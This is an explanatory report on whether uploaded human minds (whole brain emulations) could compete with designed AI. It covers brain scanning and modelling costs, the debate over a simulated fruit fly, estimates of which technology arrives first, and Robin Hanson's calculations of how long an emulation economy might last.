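# Whether uploaded humans would be outcompeted by designed AI in the long run

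## What uploaded humans and designed AI are, and what it would mean to be outcompeted

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The form that researchers have worked out furthest is whole brain emulation, in which technicians would scan a human brain in fine detail, build a software model of it, and run the model on a computer. An *emulation*, or uploaded human, is software that reproduces the working of one scanned human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. If people ever do, emulations will share hardware, and perhaps markets, with *designed AI*, meaning AI that engineers build by programming or training rather than by copying a particular brain. Today's large language models are designed AI. Whether emulations could keep a place beside such systems in the long run depends partly on technology and cost,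 and partly on what counts as keeping a place.

### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the vocabulary the field still uses. An emulation needs a brain scan, a model of how brain cells behave, and a computer large enough to run it.

The scan records which neurons connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, the wiring takes up about 2 petabytes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Current methods destroy the brain because technicians must chemically fix the tissue and slice or expand it before imaging it.

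Uploading requires both a scan and a cell model. The cell model supplies the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. In terms of an artificial neural network, the scan provides the weights, and the cell model determines how the network runs and updates.

Uploading a brain would not require understanding how it produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared uploading to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Uploading does depend on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level of detail between atoms and whole brain regions, a model can behave correctly without including anything finer. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. Most participants in the 2007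 workshop behind their report guessed that the level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

An emulation also differs from a good imitation, and Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Suppose a brain's state x(t) evolves as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) under inputs I and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model *simulates* the brain if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state yield the same outputs, within a tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if its states also change according to f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. This definition is too strict to apply literally, since even three neurons can behave chaotically and any copy will drift from its original. A workable standard is that the errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation would then do something the person might have done, though not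 necessarily what the person did.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore designed AI, even if the likeness is moving.

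The same report indicates how far there is still to go. Models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviours, and models of the fruit fly's whole brain predict how certain circuits respond. The largest densely mapped volume of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. A human sample of about the same size contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its neurons.

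### Designed AI, and the designs in between

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists four advantages an emulation might have over a designed system: the identity and expertise of a specific person, human values by construction, cognitive abilities with known bounds, and trust that people might extend to it for social or political reasons. The paper gives reasons to doubt the last two, because engineers can build bounded cognition deliberately and biological humans are available for positions of trust. None of the four makes an emulation cheaper or faster at work that a designed system can also do.

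The boundary between uploads and designed AI is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, and the capacity of connections to change. An ordinary artificial neural network sits near the bottom on most of them because it has one kind of unit, wiring that isn't based on any real brain, and little or no representation of time. Models at the top have a complete and verified wiring diagram, many cell types, and connections that grow and disappear. An engineer can build a model that ranks high on some dimensions and low on others. For instance, a network of realistic spiking neurons, wired according to statistics about many brains, would resemble a brain but not any particular person's.

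Brain-inspired designs of this sort may well come before faithful emulations. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected emulation research to lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's methods, before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Research towards emulation could therefore produce AI that competes with emulations.

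This report classifies minds mostly by descent. A brain-inspired system that copies no particular brain counts as designed AI. A *human-derived mind* is an emulation, or any mind descended from one by copying and modification. A *hybrid mind* combines all or part of an emulated brain with designed modules. Bostrom's distorted copy is a borderline case, since it comes from one person's brain but does not behave as that person would.

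None of this depends on whether emulations would be conscious, because comparing productivity means comparing what minds do and what they cost. Sandberg and Bostrom treat filling a human job, having experiences and being the same person as separate criteria for a successful emulation, and they think the first requires no strong metaphysical assumptions.

### Work, shares and control

People who predict that designed AI would outcompete uploads can mean at least three things.

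The plainest way to be outcompeted is to lose paid work. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) weighs tasks by how much people pay to get them done, so machines dominate once they, or their owners, receive almost all the money. Hanson expects that most biological humans displaced by emulations would still live in comfortable retirement on their investments, though anyone without assets, insurance or charity could starve. *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, economist Bryan Caplan's review of Hanson's book on emulations, describes the same scenario as one of zero wages and immense prosperity for biological humans. Emulations that later lost their jobs to designed AI would be in the same position as those retirees, except that they would have to pay for hardware to keep running.

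A shrinking share of minds, wealth or computing is a different outcome, because the group itself can still thrive. Hanson warned in 1994 that people who declined to have themselves copied in large numbers should expect to leave a "rich but marginalized lineage". Minds are hard to count. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed lives 1,000 subjective years (years as it experiences them) in one calendar year, so it might count as one mind or as a thousand. Designed AI can start and stop thousands of instances within an hour. Computing is easier to measure, but it overstates the position of inefficient minds, since a mind that needs more hardware to do the same job takes up a larger share.

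Being outcompeted could also mean losing control over large decisions, such as what the law permits, who commands force, and which technologies anyone may build. Hanson supposes that humans could keep choosing high-level policies after machines take over decisions that require detailed knowledge of context. Caplan expects biological humans to stay in charge if the newcomers are robot-like, but he expects human-like newcomers to do terrible things to the first generation of humans they meet. Humans may therefore keep control long after they lose their jobs, or they may be a wealthy minority that loses it suddenly.

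These measures can differ widely. Suppose a future world holds a quadrillion minds, of which 10 billion, or one in 100,000, are emulations. Designed AI does all the paid work, but the emulations own 10% of the world's wealth.

- Measured by work, they have lost completely.
- Measured by headcount, they are a rounding error, although there are more of them than there are people alive today.
- Measured by wealth, they are a substantial minority, and the average emulation owns 10,000 times the average wealth per mind.
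- Measured by computing, they hold about 1%, if each needs 1,000 times the hardware of a typical designed mind.
- Control is undetermined. One vote per mind would give them 0.001% of the votes, votes in proportion to wealth would give them 10%, and a constitution that reserved a veto for human-derived minds could leave them in charge of whatever it covered.

Measuring wealth at a single moment also doesn't show whether the emulations' share is rising or falling. Suppose they start with 10% of all wealth but spend so much on staying alive that their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%. After fifty years they would be more than eleven times richer, but their share would have fallen to about 1%.

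### What would count as surviving

The measures show how well a group is doing but don't define who belongs to it. There is also more than one defensible standard for membership.

The strictest standard requires a *faithful copy* of a person. Sandberg and Bostrom say an individual emulation must keep most of the original's memories and skills and resemble that brain more than any other. In the limiting case, friends could not tell its answers from the original's. This standard may be hard to meet even when the emulation is first run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably alter how people learn and feel, and infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change would be recognisable as the person but have altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. It could also matter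 whose copies survive. Hanson predicts that most emulations would descend from fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. If so, faithful copies could be very common while nearly everyone now living had none.

A looser standard accepts a changed descendant that still counts as the person's *successor*. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) considers a mind whose whole cognitive architecture is replaced by a different one. He finds it reasonable to say that the original person survives, provided that the components are replaced one at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Philosophers disagree about what makes anyone the same person over time, and how much a lineage can change and still meet this standard is discussed later. The choice of standard affects the verdict. If heavily modified descendants of emulations took every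 job from unmodified ones, human-derived minds would have won even though faithful copies had lost.

The weakest standard is *inheritance*, under which no person survives in any form but later minds and societies keep some human mental structure or human institutions. Hanson's blog post *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* (an "em" is his word for an emulation) explains it through an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. The engineer should hope that Microsoft's frameworks last, because people are more likely to redesign everything from scratch when the frameworks are new. Similarly, Hanson argues, a period of emulations would keep work, trade and politics fitted to human minds for longer, and engineers would learn to take brains apart and reuse the pieces. A reader of the post reasonably questioned how much of a legacy this would be, asking what lasting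 mark horses had left on transport. Designed AI may partly meet this standard without any uploading, because language models absorb so much from human writing.

Consciousness matters to this question, although it made no difference to productivity. Caplan complained at Econlib (2016) that Hanson claims to bypass the philosophy of mind but tacitly assumes that emulations are as human as anyone else. A reader who rejects that assumption could accept every economic claim about emulations and still deny that their success would be humanity's.

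### Three starting situations

How the competition goes depends on who is already there when it begins.

*Emulations arrive first.* In Hanson's 1994 article, computers reach the power of a brain before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence, so people copy brains instead. His example is a contract lawyer who agrees to new copies of herself as long as their wages make life worth living. A few such people are enough to push the wage for contract law down to the lowest that any of them accepts, while total wealth rises. The emulation era might last only about two calendar years, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Hanson's book, but designed AI would then face rivals that already owned the firms and wrote the laws. In 2016 he expected the technologies for emulation within roughly a century, and ordinary software able to do almost all jobs only after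 two to four centuries. Progress in designed AI since then has made that ordering much harder to defend.

If designed AI arrives first, emulations enter an economy in which other minds already do the work. They have no period of high wages in which to save, and they depend on wealth that biological humans pass to them or on customers who want a particular person. The 2026 LessWrong essay considers this order likely, with a gap of at least about a year even if highly capable AI helps develop the scanning and the cell models.

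*Governments agree to hold back designed AI while emulations mature.* According to the essay, the case for investing in emulation is strongest under a global moratorium on further AI development. A moratorium would not remove existing AI, which might by then be strong enough to compete with emulations for most jobs. It would also have to last until emulations were ready.

### The estimates a judgement needs

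Predicting the long-run outcome from a starting situation requires eight estimates. A bad result on one of them doesn't necessarily mean that emulations would disappear. Emulations that cost far too much to run to support themselves by working could live off secure property for a very long time, and cheap ones could still disappear if better minds were cheaper.

| Estimate | What it can change in the answer |
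|---|---|
| Which technology comes first, and by how much | Which starting situation applies, and who holds the wealth and offices when the competition begins |
| How long an emulation era would last | How much time emulations have to save, make laws and improve themselves |
| What each kind of mind costs to run | Whether an emulation's wage could cover its hardware, and how many emulations a given fortune could support |
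| How well human mental software works on equal hardware | Whether cheaper computing rescues emulations or helps their rivals just as much |
| How far an emulated brain can be improved | Whether emulations can close a gap in ability, and whether the result is still a faithful copy or at best a successor |
| Whether emulated brains combine well with designed modules | Whether the human part of a hybrid mind goes on earning its keep |
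| What law, property and coordination can protect | Whether minds that have lost their work also lose their wealth and their say |
| Whether an uploaded civilization could safely build designed AI | Whether a lead for emulations becomes a lasting position or only a delay |

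## Estimating which comes first, and with how large a lead

The order of arrival comes down to three quantities. *A* is the year in which designed AI can do most paid work at least as well as people. *U* is the year in which neuroscientists would finish a human emulation without such AI to help them. *L* is the time they would need if they did have its help. Emulations then arrive in year *E*, where

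E = min(U, A + L).

Emulations come first only if U, the date neuroscientists would produce them without AI's help, is earlier than A, the date designed AI arrives. Otherwise designed AI leads by U − A or by L, the time needed to produce emulations with AI's help, whichever is shorter. Suppose A is 2035, U is 2048 and L is eighteen months. Emulations would trail by thirteen years without AI's help, but with it they arrive in the middle of 2036. If A is 2075 instead, emulations still arrive in 2048 and lead by 27 years.

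### Scanning and functionalization

An estimate of U has to cover both scanning the brain and modeling its cells. Researchers call the modeling *functionalization*, which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change.

Scanning is further along. In the established method, technicians cut a fixed brain into slices about 30 nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope. The 2026 LessWrong essay on emulation and the AI transition calculates that scanning a human brain this way would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also shows which receptor proteins sit at a synapse, which electron images mostly can't. The essay estimates that a scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion if engineers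 can pair this method with the fastest existing light microscopes.

People then have to correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. In the best human sample, this took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), reports that a Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts proofreading about eightyfold. Even then, a whole brain would take nearly two million people a year of full-time work, but costs are falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse wiring map to take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion in proofreading alone. Schons now thinks one could be completed in about five years for $100 million.

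This work is largely done for the fruit fly. A consortium published the wiring of an adult brain in 2024. A map of the fly's entire nervous system followed in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September, Google and the Janelia research campus released another map, with more than 166,000 neurons from an adult male, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026).

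Functionalization is harder to date because nobody knows how much work it requires. Researchers have had good equations for decades for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and whole connections grow or vanish over days and weeks. These slower changes depend on gene expression and protein synthesis, which current models leave out. Measuring synapses throughout a brain requires dead tissue, so researchers can't track how the same synapses change over time. Most models therefore keep connection strengths fixed. According to the LessWrong essay, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form memories. The essay estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons update would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows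 which number of measurements is closer to what a faithful model needs.

Researchers can map a nervous system long before they can model it well, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. They published the wiring of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, but the leading whole-worm model still does little more than crawl, and its synapses don't change. Schons thinks critics make too much of this. A crawling worm twists so fast that microscopes lose track of its cells, and the best recordings cover half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely.

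That may explain the difficulty with the worm, but recording large brains is a separate problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. By Schons's figures, recording a human brain would require 17.2 trillion readings per second, while the best mouse recordings reach roughly 20 million. At the pace since 2008, closing that gap would take another fifty years.

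The hope in both sources is therefore to take a shortcut and infer what a neuron does from its shape and molecules. Laboratories could learn to do this in small animals and then apply the method to large ones. They would need activity recordings and wiring maps from the same animal, and such datasets are rare. One team has recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. If the shortcut works, U could come decades earlier. Faster computers would help much less. Researchers at Fudan University already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons in 2024, at 1/120 of natural speed, but they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan.

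### Eon Systems' simulated fly

In March 2026 many people got the impression that someone had solved both problems for the fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that his San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had uploaded a fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The brain model combined the wiring, connection weights estimated from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires.

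Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days later and is much more modest. It describes how engineers joined existing models of the fly's brain and body in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust on its antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in a brain model of about 140,000 neurons. After activity has spread for 15 milliseconds, the software reads a handful of *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". To move the legs, it uses controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. In the video, the fly finds its way to food by taste, stops to clean itself, and eats.

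Engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual neurons that light up in the video have little effect on what the fly does. Eon used only a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons in a real fly. Learning and plasticity are largely missing, so the simulated fly can't remember where it found the banana. Hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing too.

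Neuroscientists objected mainly that the body model produced most of the behavior in the video. A real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply posted on LessWrong, points out that the video would look much the same if the entire simulated brain were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

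Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx*, a preprint released about two weeks after the announcement. They connected a model of the *worm's* wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network between the two by trial and error until the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says a random network might have made the fly walk too. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, concedes in the same article that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

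The sphinx experiment has gaps as well. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* noted that the team had not tried random or shuffled wiring, which would show whether the worm's brain contributed anything. One reviewer added that worm circuits produce rhythms, which are much of what walking needs. Eon's hand-chosen links also differ from the network that Brunton's group trained. The experiment is strong evidence that we can infer little about a brain from lifelike walking. It doesn't show that the fly's wiring is uninformative. The 2024 brain model that Eon built on had matched recordings from real flies reasonably well during feeding.

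A harder test would be to teach a living fly something, scan its brain, and test whether a model built from the scan has the memory. Nobody has done this with a fly or even a worm. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, called for the field to agree on success criteria before anyone announces another upload.

### Dates and budgets without advanced AI

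Schons expects a well-validated model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could arrive ten years later, and the human one could arrive twenty to fifty years later. His figures imply a U between about 2048 and the end of the century.

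The budget already assumes that equipment gets cheaper. Schons also scales up today's cost of mapping a mouse brain and estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about a hundred billion dollars, not including the cost of modelling the neurons.

A more serious problem is that the date is for a generic human brain. Researchers will have to pool data from many donors, so Schons expects that the first models won't reproduce any particular person's memories or personality. Emulations of specific people would come later. Kenneth Hayworth, head of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a longtime advocate of uploading, is even more pessimistic. In a statement on the Eon video, he said human uploading was many decades away, perhaps centuries.

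More funding could change this. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people who work directly on brain emulation, and the LessWrong essay puts the field's annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars, while AI receives hundreds of billions. A field this small couldn't absorb a thousandfold increase quickly, but a forecast that extrapolates from its present size would be wrong if governments or AI companies wanted emulations enough to fund them heavily.

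### How long emulation would take with AI's help

Very capable AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write simulation software almost instantly. The LessWrong essay estimates L from the steps that would still take time, and lists three that have to happen in sequence.

| Step | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least one batch to derive the rules and another to check them | 3–12 |
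| Test on a mouse | Technicians scan a mouse brain, run the model, compare its behaviour with the animal's, and probably repeat | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | Technicians fix, expand, stain and image the tissue | 2–4 |

A mouse emulation is meaningless until the rules are roughly right. The mouse has to come before the human because scanning destroys the brain, so if technicians discover afterwards that they failed to stain for an important protein, they can't go back. The steps take 7 to 20 months in total. The essay's own estimate is about six months if everything works the first time, and quite possibly more than twelve. If researchers had to do every step twice, L would be 14 to 40 months. A cautious team might also want to test on monkeys.

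These figures assume a large industrial effort. Scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Doing it in three months would require four times as many of both, and somebody would have to build the 64,000 microscopes during the earlier steps. The essay allows around $10 billion for equipment. L is therefore a minimum, counted from the day somebody commits that money. This may not happen for a long time if designed AI is already doing the work people once wanted emulations for.

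L could also be shorter if accurate molecular simulations replaced most of the experiments on living neurons. A completely different way of scanning would save more time, but according to the essay, even superintelligent AI probably wouldn't find one. The scanner would have to extract petabytes of detail from a living brain, and no known physical channel can carry that much without damaging the tissue. Schons has a similar doubt about AI in general. AI can speed up individual steps enormously, but the pipeline has dozens of them, and many are limited by the speed of chemical processes.

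### Designed AI in December 2026

Estimates of A have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the forecasts, written for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. The estimates depend heavily on the wording of the question, and in the same survey the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

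The researchers answered that survey in 2023, and AI has taken on more research since. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

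A is still in the future, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Designed AI therefore still has to improve before it can do most jobs, while emulation has not yet produced a worm that learns.

### Why Hanson expected the opposite order

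The best-known case for emulations arriving first rests on an informal survey. Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, asked experienced researchers he met how far their own subfields had come toward human ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5–10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. Dividing twenty years by 10% and by 5% gave him an estimate of two to four centuries for designed AI, compared with about one century for emulation.

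Hanson asked experts about the past because they ought to know more about what has happened in their own field than about what will happen in all fields. For five decades, AI researchers who made public predictions had been saying that human-level AI was about thirty years away, and the early predictions had already proved wrong. Hanson also observed that automation had displaced jobs at a slow and fairly steady rate while computers improved exponentially. He inferred that jobs differ enormously in the computing power they require, and that the steady rate could continue.

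This estimate is weak because it assumes a constant rate of progress. If the first 7.5% took twenty years, the remaining 92.5% would take 247 years at a constant rate, but only about 26 if the rate doubled every five years. Twenty years of slow progress can't rule out the second case, because the doubling may not have begun. In AI it began when developers found that large neural networks improved predictably with more computing power and data, and investors paid for far more of both. Researchers who measured progress subfield by subfield were also poorly positioned to foresee this, because one method ended up advancing language, vision and programming together. The respondents also couldn't know how much progress was still needed, so their percentages were themselves guesses about the future.

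Emulation forecasts can be wrong in the same way. The fifty-year estimate for recording a whole human brain is also extrapolated from a trend, and it would become irrelevant if researchers found a way to infer function from structure.

It is unclear whether Hanson still expects emulations to come first. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that in March 2026 he reposted a complaint by Hayworth, who, like him, advises Eon Systems. Hayworth had told the company not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence. The repost suggests only that Hanson thinks emulation is less advanced than Eon's announcement implied.

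### Whether emulation research speeds up its rival

The formula treats A and U as independent, but they may not be. Critics of emulation research argue that anyone who gets close to uploading a person will already have advanced designed AI.

They argue that researchers will understand some of the brain's cell types, learning rules and regions years before others, because the parts differ greatly in difficulty. To get a working model sooner, researchers will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole performs well. This makes the model more capable but no more human. Other developers can then take the model, or the published methods behind it, and scale it up. They might enlarge a model of a mouse's cortex far beyond its natural size and train it on whatever they liked. Designed systems would then be using the brain's most useful tricks before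 anyone had uploaded a human. A secret project could avoid this in principle, but emulation needs so many specialists and so much equipment that leaks seem likely.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees about projects that aim at a complete human emulation but disagrees about wiring maps. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and thousands of small studies have already described its components. A whole-brain map would add little to that work because it shows what an animal has learned rather than how it learns. The map would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where a few thousand distinct groups of neurons produce innate drives such as hunger and, possibly, compassion. Byrnes thinks understanding these groups could help people build AI with good motives, and that laboratories now characterise only about ten a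 year.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone will emulate a brain without understanding it. A simulation of every transistor in the 1972 arcade game *Pong* can't run in real time even on a modern computer, but a programmer who understands the game can easily rewrite it. If brains are similar, researchers will have to learn the brain's algorithm before they can run a person, and anyone who knows it can use it to build designed AI.

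How much this matters depends on how AI is progressing. AI companies are now advancing rapidly with almost no help from brain scans, and the LessWrong essay estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would make human-level AI arrive about a day sooner. The effect would be larger if designed AI stalled for lack of new ideas. But a long stall is also the main way emulations could come first, so the argument counts most against emulations in the futures where they have a chance.

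### Weighting the three starting situations

For emulations to arrive first, designed AI would have to remain unable to do most paid work until the late 2040s without anyone deliberately holding it back. Emulation would also have to keep to a schedule that Schons calls optimistic, and produce a particular person rather than a generic brain. If the first condition has a 10% chance and the second 20%, emulations have a 2% chance of arriving first. This is probably too high, since a stall in AI would deprive neuroscientists of better AI tools, and partial brain models might end the stall.

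A deliberate halt is somewhat more likely. The LessWrong essay gives a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit a global moratorium, assuming emulations would be useful. How long a moratorium could last depends on law and coordination, and some would collapse before emulations were ready. If half lasted long enough, the chance of this situation would be 5%.

That leaves about a 93% chance that designed AI arrives first, with a lead of at least a year and perhaps much longer. These percentages are rough judgements, but doubling the two small ones would still leave designed AI with 86%. Even a one-year lead is substantial at the current pace, given that Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from under 1% to 26% in six months.

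The evidence most favourable to emulations would be a model of an individual animal that kept what the animal had learned and went on learning. Such a model of a fly before 2030 would make Schons's dates look realistic, and one of a mouse in the early 2030s would justify making U earlier by a decade or more. Emulation funding in the tens of billions would have a similar effect if it paid for research on how neurons change as well as for microscopes. Several years without improvement on tests like Epoch's would make A later, and a signed treaty with working inspections would make the deliberate halt more likely.

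Sarma and colleagues name two developments that would make long AI timelines hard to defend: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would reduce the 2% probability that emulations arrive first to almost zero.

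## Calculating how long an emulation era would last

If emulations come first, they would do most of the world's work until designed AI could do it better or more cheaply. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says this era "may only last a year or two" and that he doesn't know what would follow. He also thinks emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so two calendar years would feel like 2,000 years to them.

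### Where the year or two comes from

The forecast is based partly on human history, which Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, divides into foraging, farming and industry. Each era had larger communities and faster growth than the one before, but a similar total number of people lived during each. If the pattern continues, the next economy will double in less than a month and its era will last a year or two.

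Hanson also estimates the economy's doubling time from manufacturing, in a passage Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, a critique on the blog Slate Star Codex. Factories and machine shops today need about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain. The economy can't double that fast now because new machines need workers, and people take decades to raise and train. That limit would disappear once factories could make workers as quickly as machines, by building hardware and copying emulations onto it. Hanson thinks further innovation could shorten the doubling time to a week or even a day.

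The economy's doubling time also explains the typical speed of emulations. Jobs change as the economy grows, so an emulation's early training goes out of date after roughly one doubling. An emulation can get a subjective century of work out of that training only if it runs fast enough to fit the century into one doubling. At 1,000 times human speed, it experiences about 83 years in a month.

The historical pattern is weak evidence because it rests on only three eras. It also doesn't account for the state of AI research, so extrapolating from it gives an emulation era of a year or two whether designed AI is centuries away or nearly finished.

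### Counting the doublings that remain

Hanson takes AI research into account in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post for readers who thought designed AI would follow the first emulations within hours. He measures time in economic doublings. He argues that the economy grows mainly through innovation, so when it doubles, people have on average doubled their abilities across all sectors. If AI research keeps pace with innovation elsewhere, each doubling brings the same amount of AI progress, however long the doubling takes.

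The calculation has four steps:

1. At past rates, designed AI needs another two to four centuries. Hanson takes three.
2. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries is twenty doublings.
3. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain.
4. If the emulation economy doubles every month, those ten doublings take ten months.

The economy would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and typical emulations would live through roughly ten subjective centuries.

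Hanson notes that researchers could inspect emulated brains and experiment with variations, which might speed up AI in particular. He doubts that this would even double the pace, because it would be like trying to learn programming by reading somebody else's tangled code. If it did double the pace, each doubling of the economy would bring as much AI progress as two would otherwise, and the era would last five months.

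Copying would lengthen the era, because an economy can grow by making more emulations without any innovation. If half of all growth came from copying, each step of innovation would take two economic doublings, and the era would last twenty months. Hanson also expected computer hardware to improve more slowly, relative to other areas of innovation, than it had in past decades, which would delay designed AI further.

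### A formula for the length of the era

The calculation needs five inputs:

- *R* is the AI progress still needed when emulations take over, in years at the pace before they arrived.
- *T* is the economy's doubling time before they arrived, about fifteen years.
- *d* is the doubling time of the emulation economy.
- *a* is how much AI research speeds up relative to other innovation. It is 1 if they speed up equally.
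- *c* is the share of growth that comes from innovation rather than copying.

The length of the era is then

(R ÷ T) × d ÷ (a × c).

Hanson's main case has R = 150 years, d = one month, and a and c both equal to 1. Of these, his estimate of how much AI progress remains now looks least plausible, for the reasons in the last section. If only ten years of AI progress remained, the era would last 10/15 of a doubling, or about three weeks.

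| AI progress remaining | Main case | AI research twice as fast | Half of growth from copying | Subjective time in main case | Growth of the economy in main case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 10 months | 5 months | 20 months | 830 years | about 1,000-fold |
| 27 years | 55 days | 27 days | 110 days | 150 years | 3.5-fold |
| 10 years | 20 days | 10 days | 41 days | 56 years | 59% |
| 2 years | 4 days | 2 days | 8 days | 11 years | 10% |

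The 27-year row comes from an example in the last section, in which emulations arrived in 2048 and designed AI would have arrived in 2075. That example assumed AI would progress at an ordinary pace. With the economy doubling monthly, emulations would make the same 27 years of progress in less than two months.

The amount of AI research remaining matters more than Hanson's adjustments. Doubling the speed of AI research or halving the share of innovation changes the result by a factor of two, whereas reducing the remaining research from 150 years to ten changes it by a factor of fifteen. The doubling time can also greatly change how long the era lasts in calendar time. If the economy doubled once a year instead of once a month, the era would last eight months instead of three weeks, which might give a human legislature time to act. But the economy would still grow by only 59% before designed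 AI caught up.

The formula also counts time only from when the economy is already doubling every month, and reaching that rate takes time. Hanson told MIT that the transition to an emulation economy could happen within five years. If designed AI were ten years away at the old pace of research, five years of transition at that pace would complete half the remaining work before the era began. At twice the old pace, all of the work would be finished by then, and there would be no emulation era.

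### A million fast researchers

Many of Hanson's readers think he allows emulations too much time, even if little AI research remains to be done. As he states their argument, there might be a million emulated AI researchers, each 100 times as good as the average researcher and running a million times faster. If the world has had only a thousand average researchers at a time, progress would be 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. The reward for finishing first would be large enough to pay for the project.

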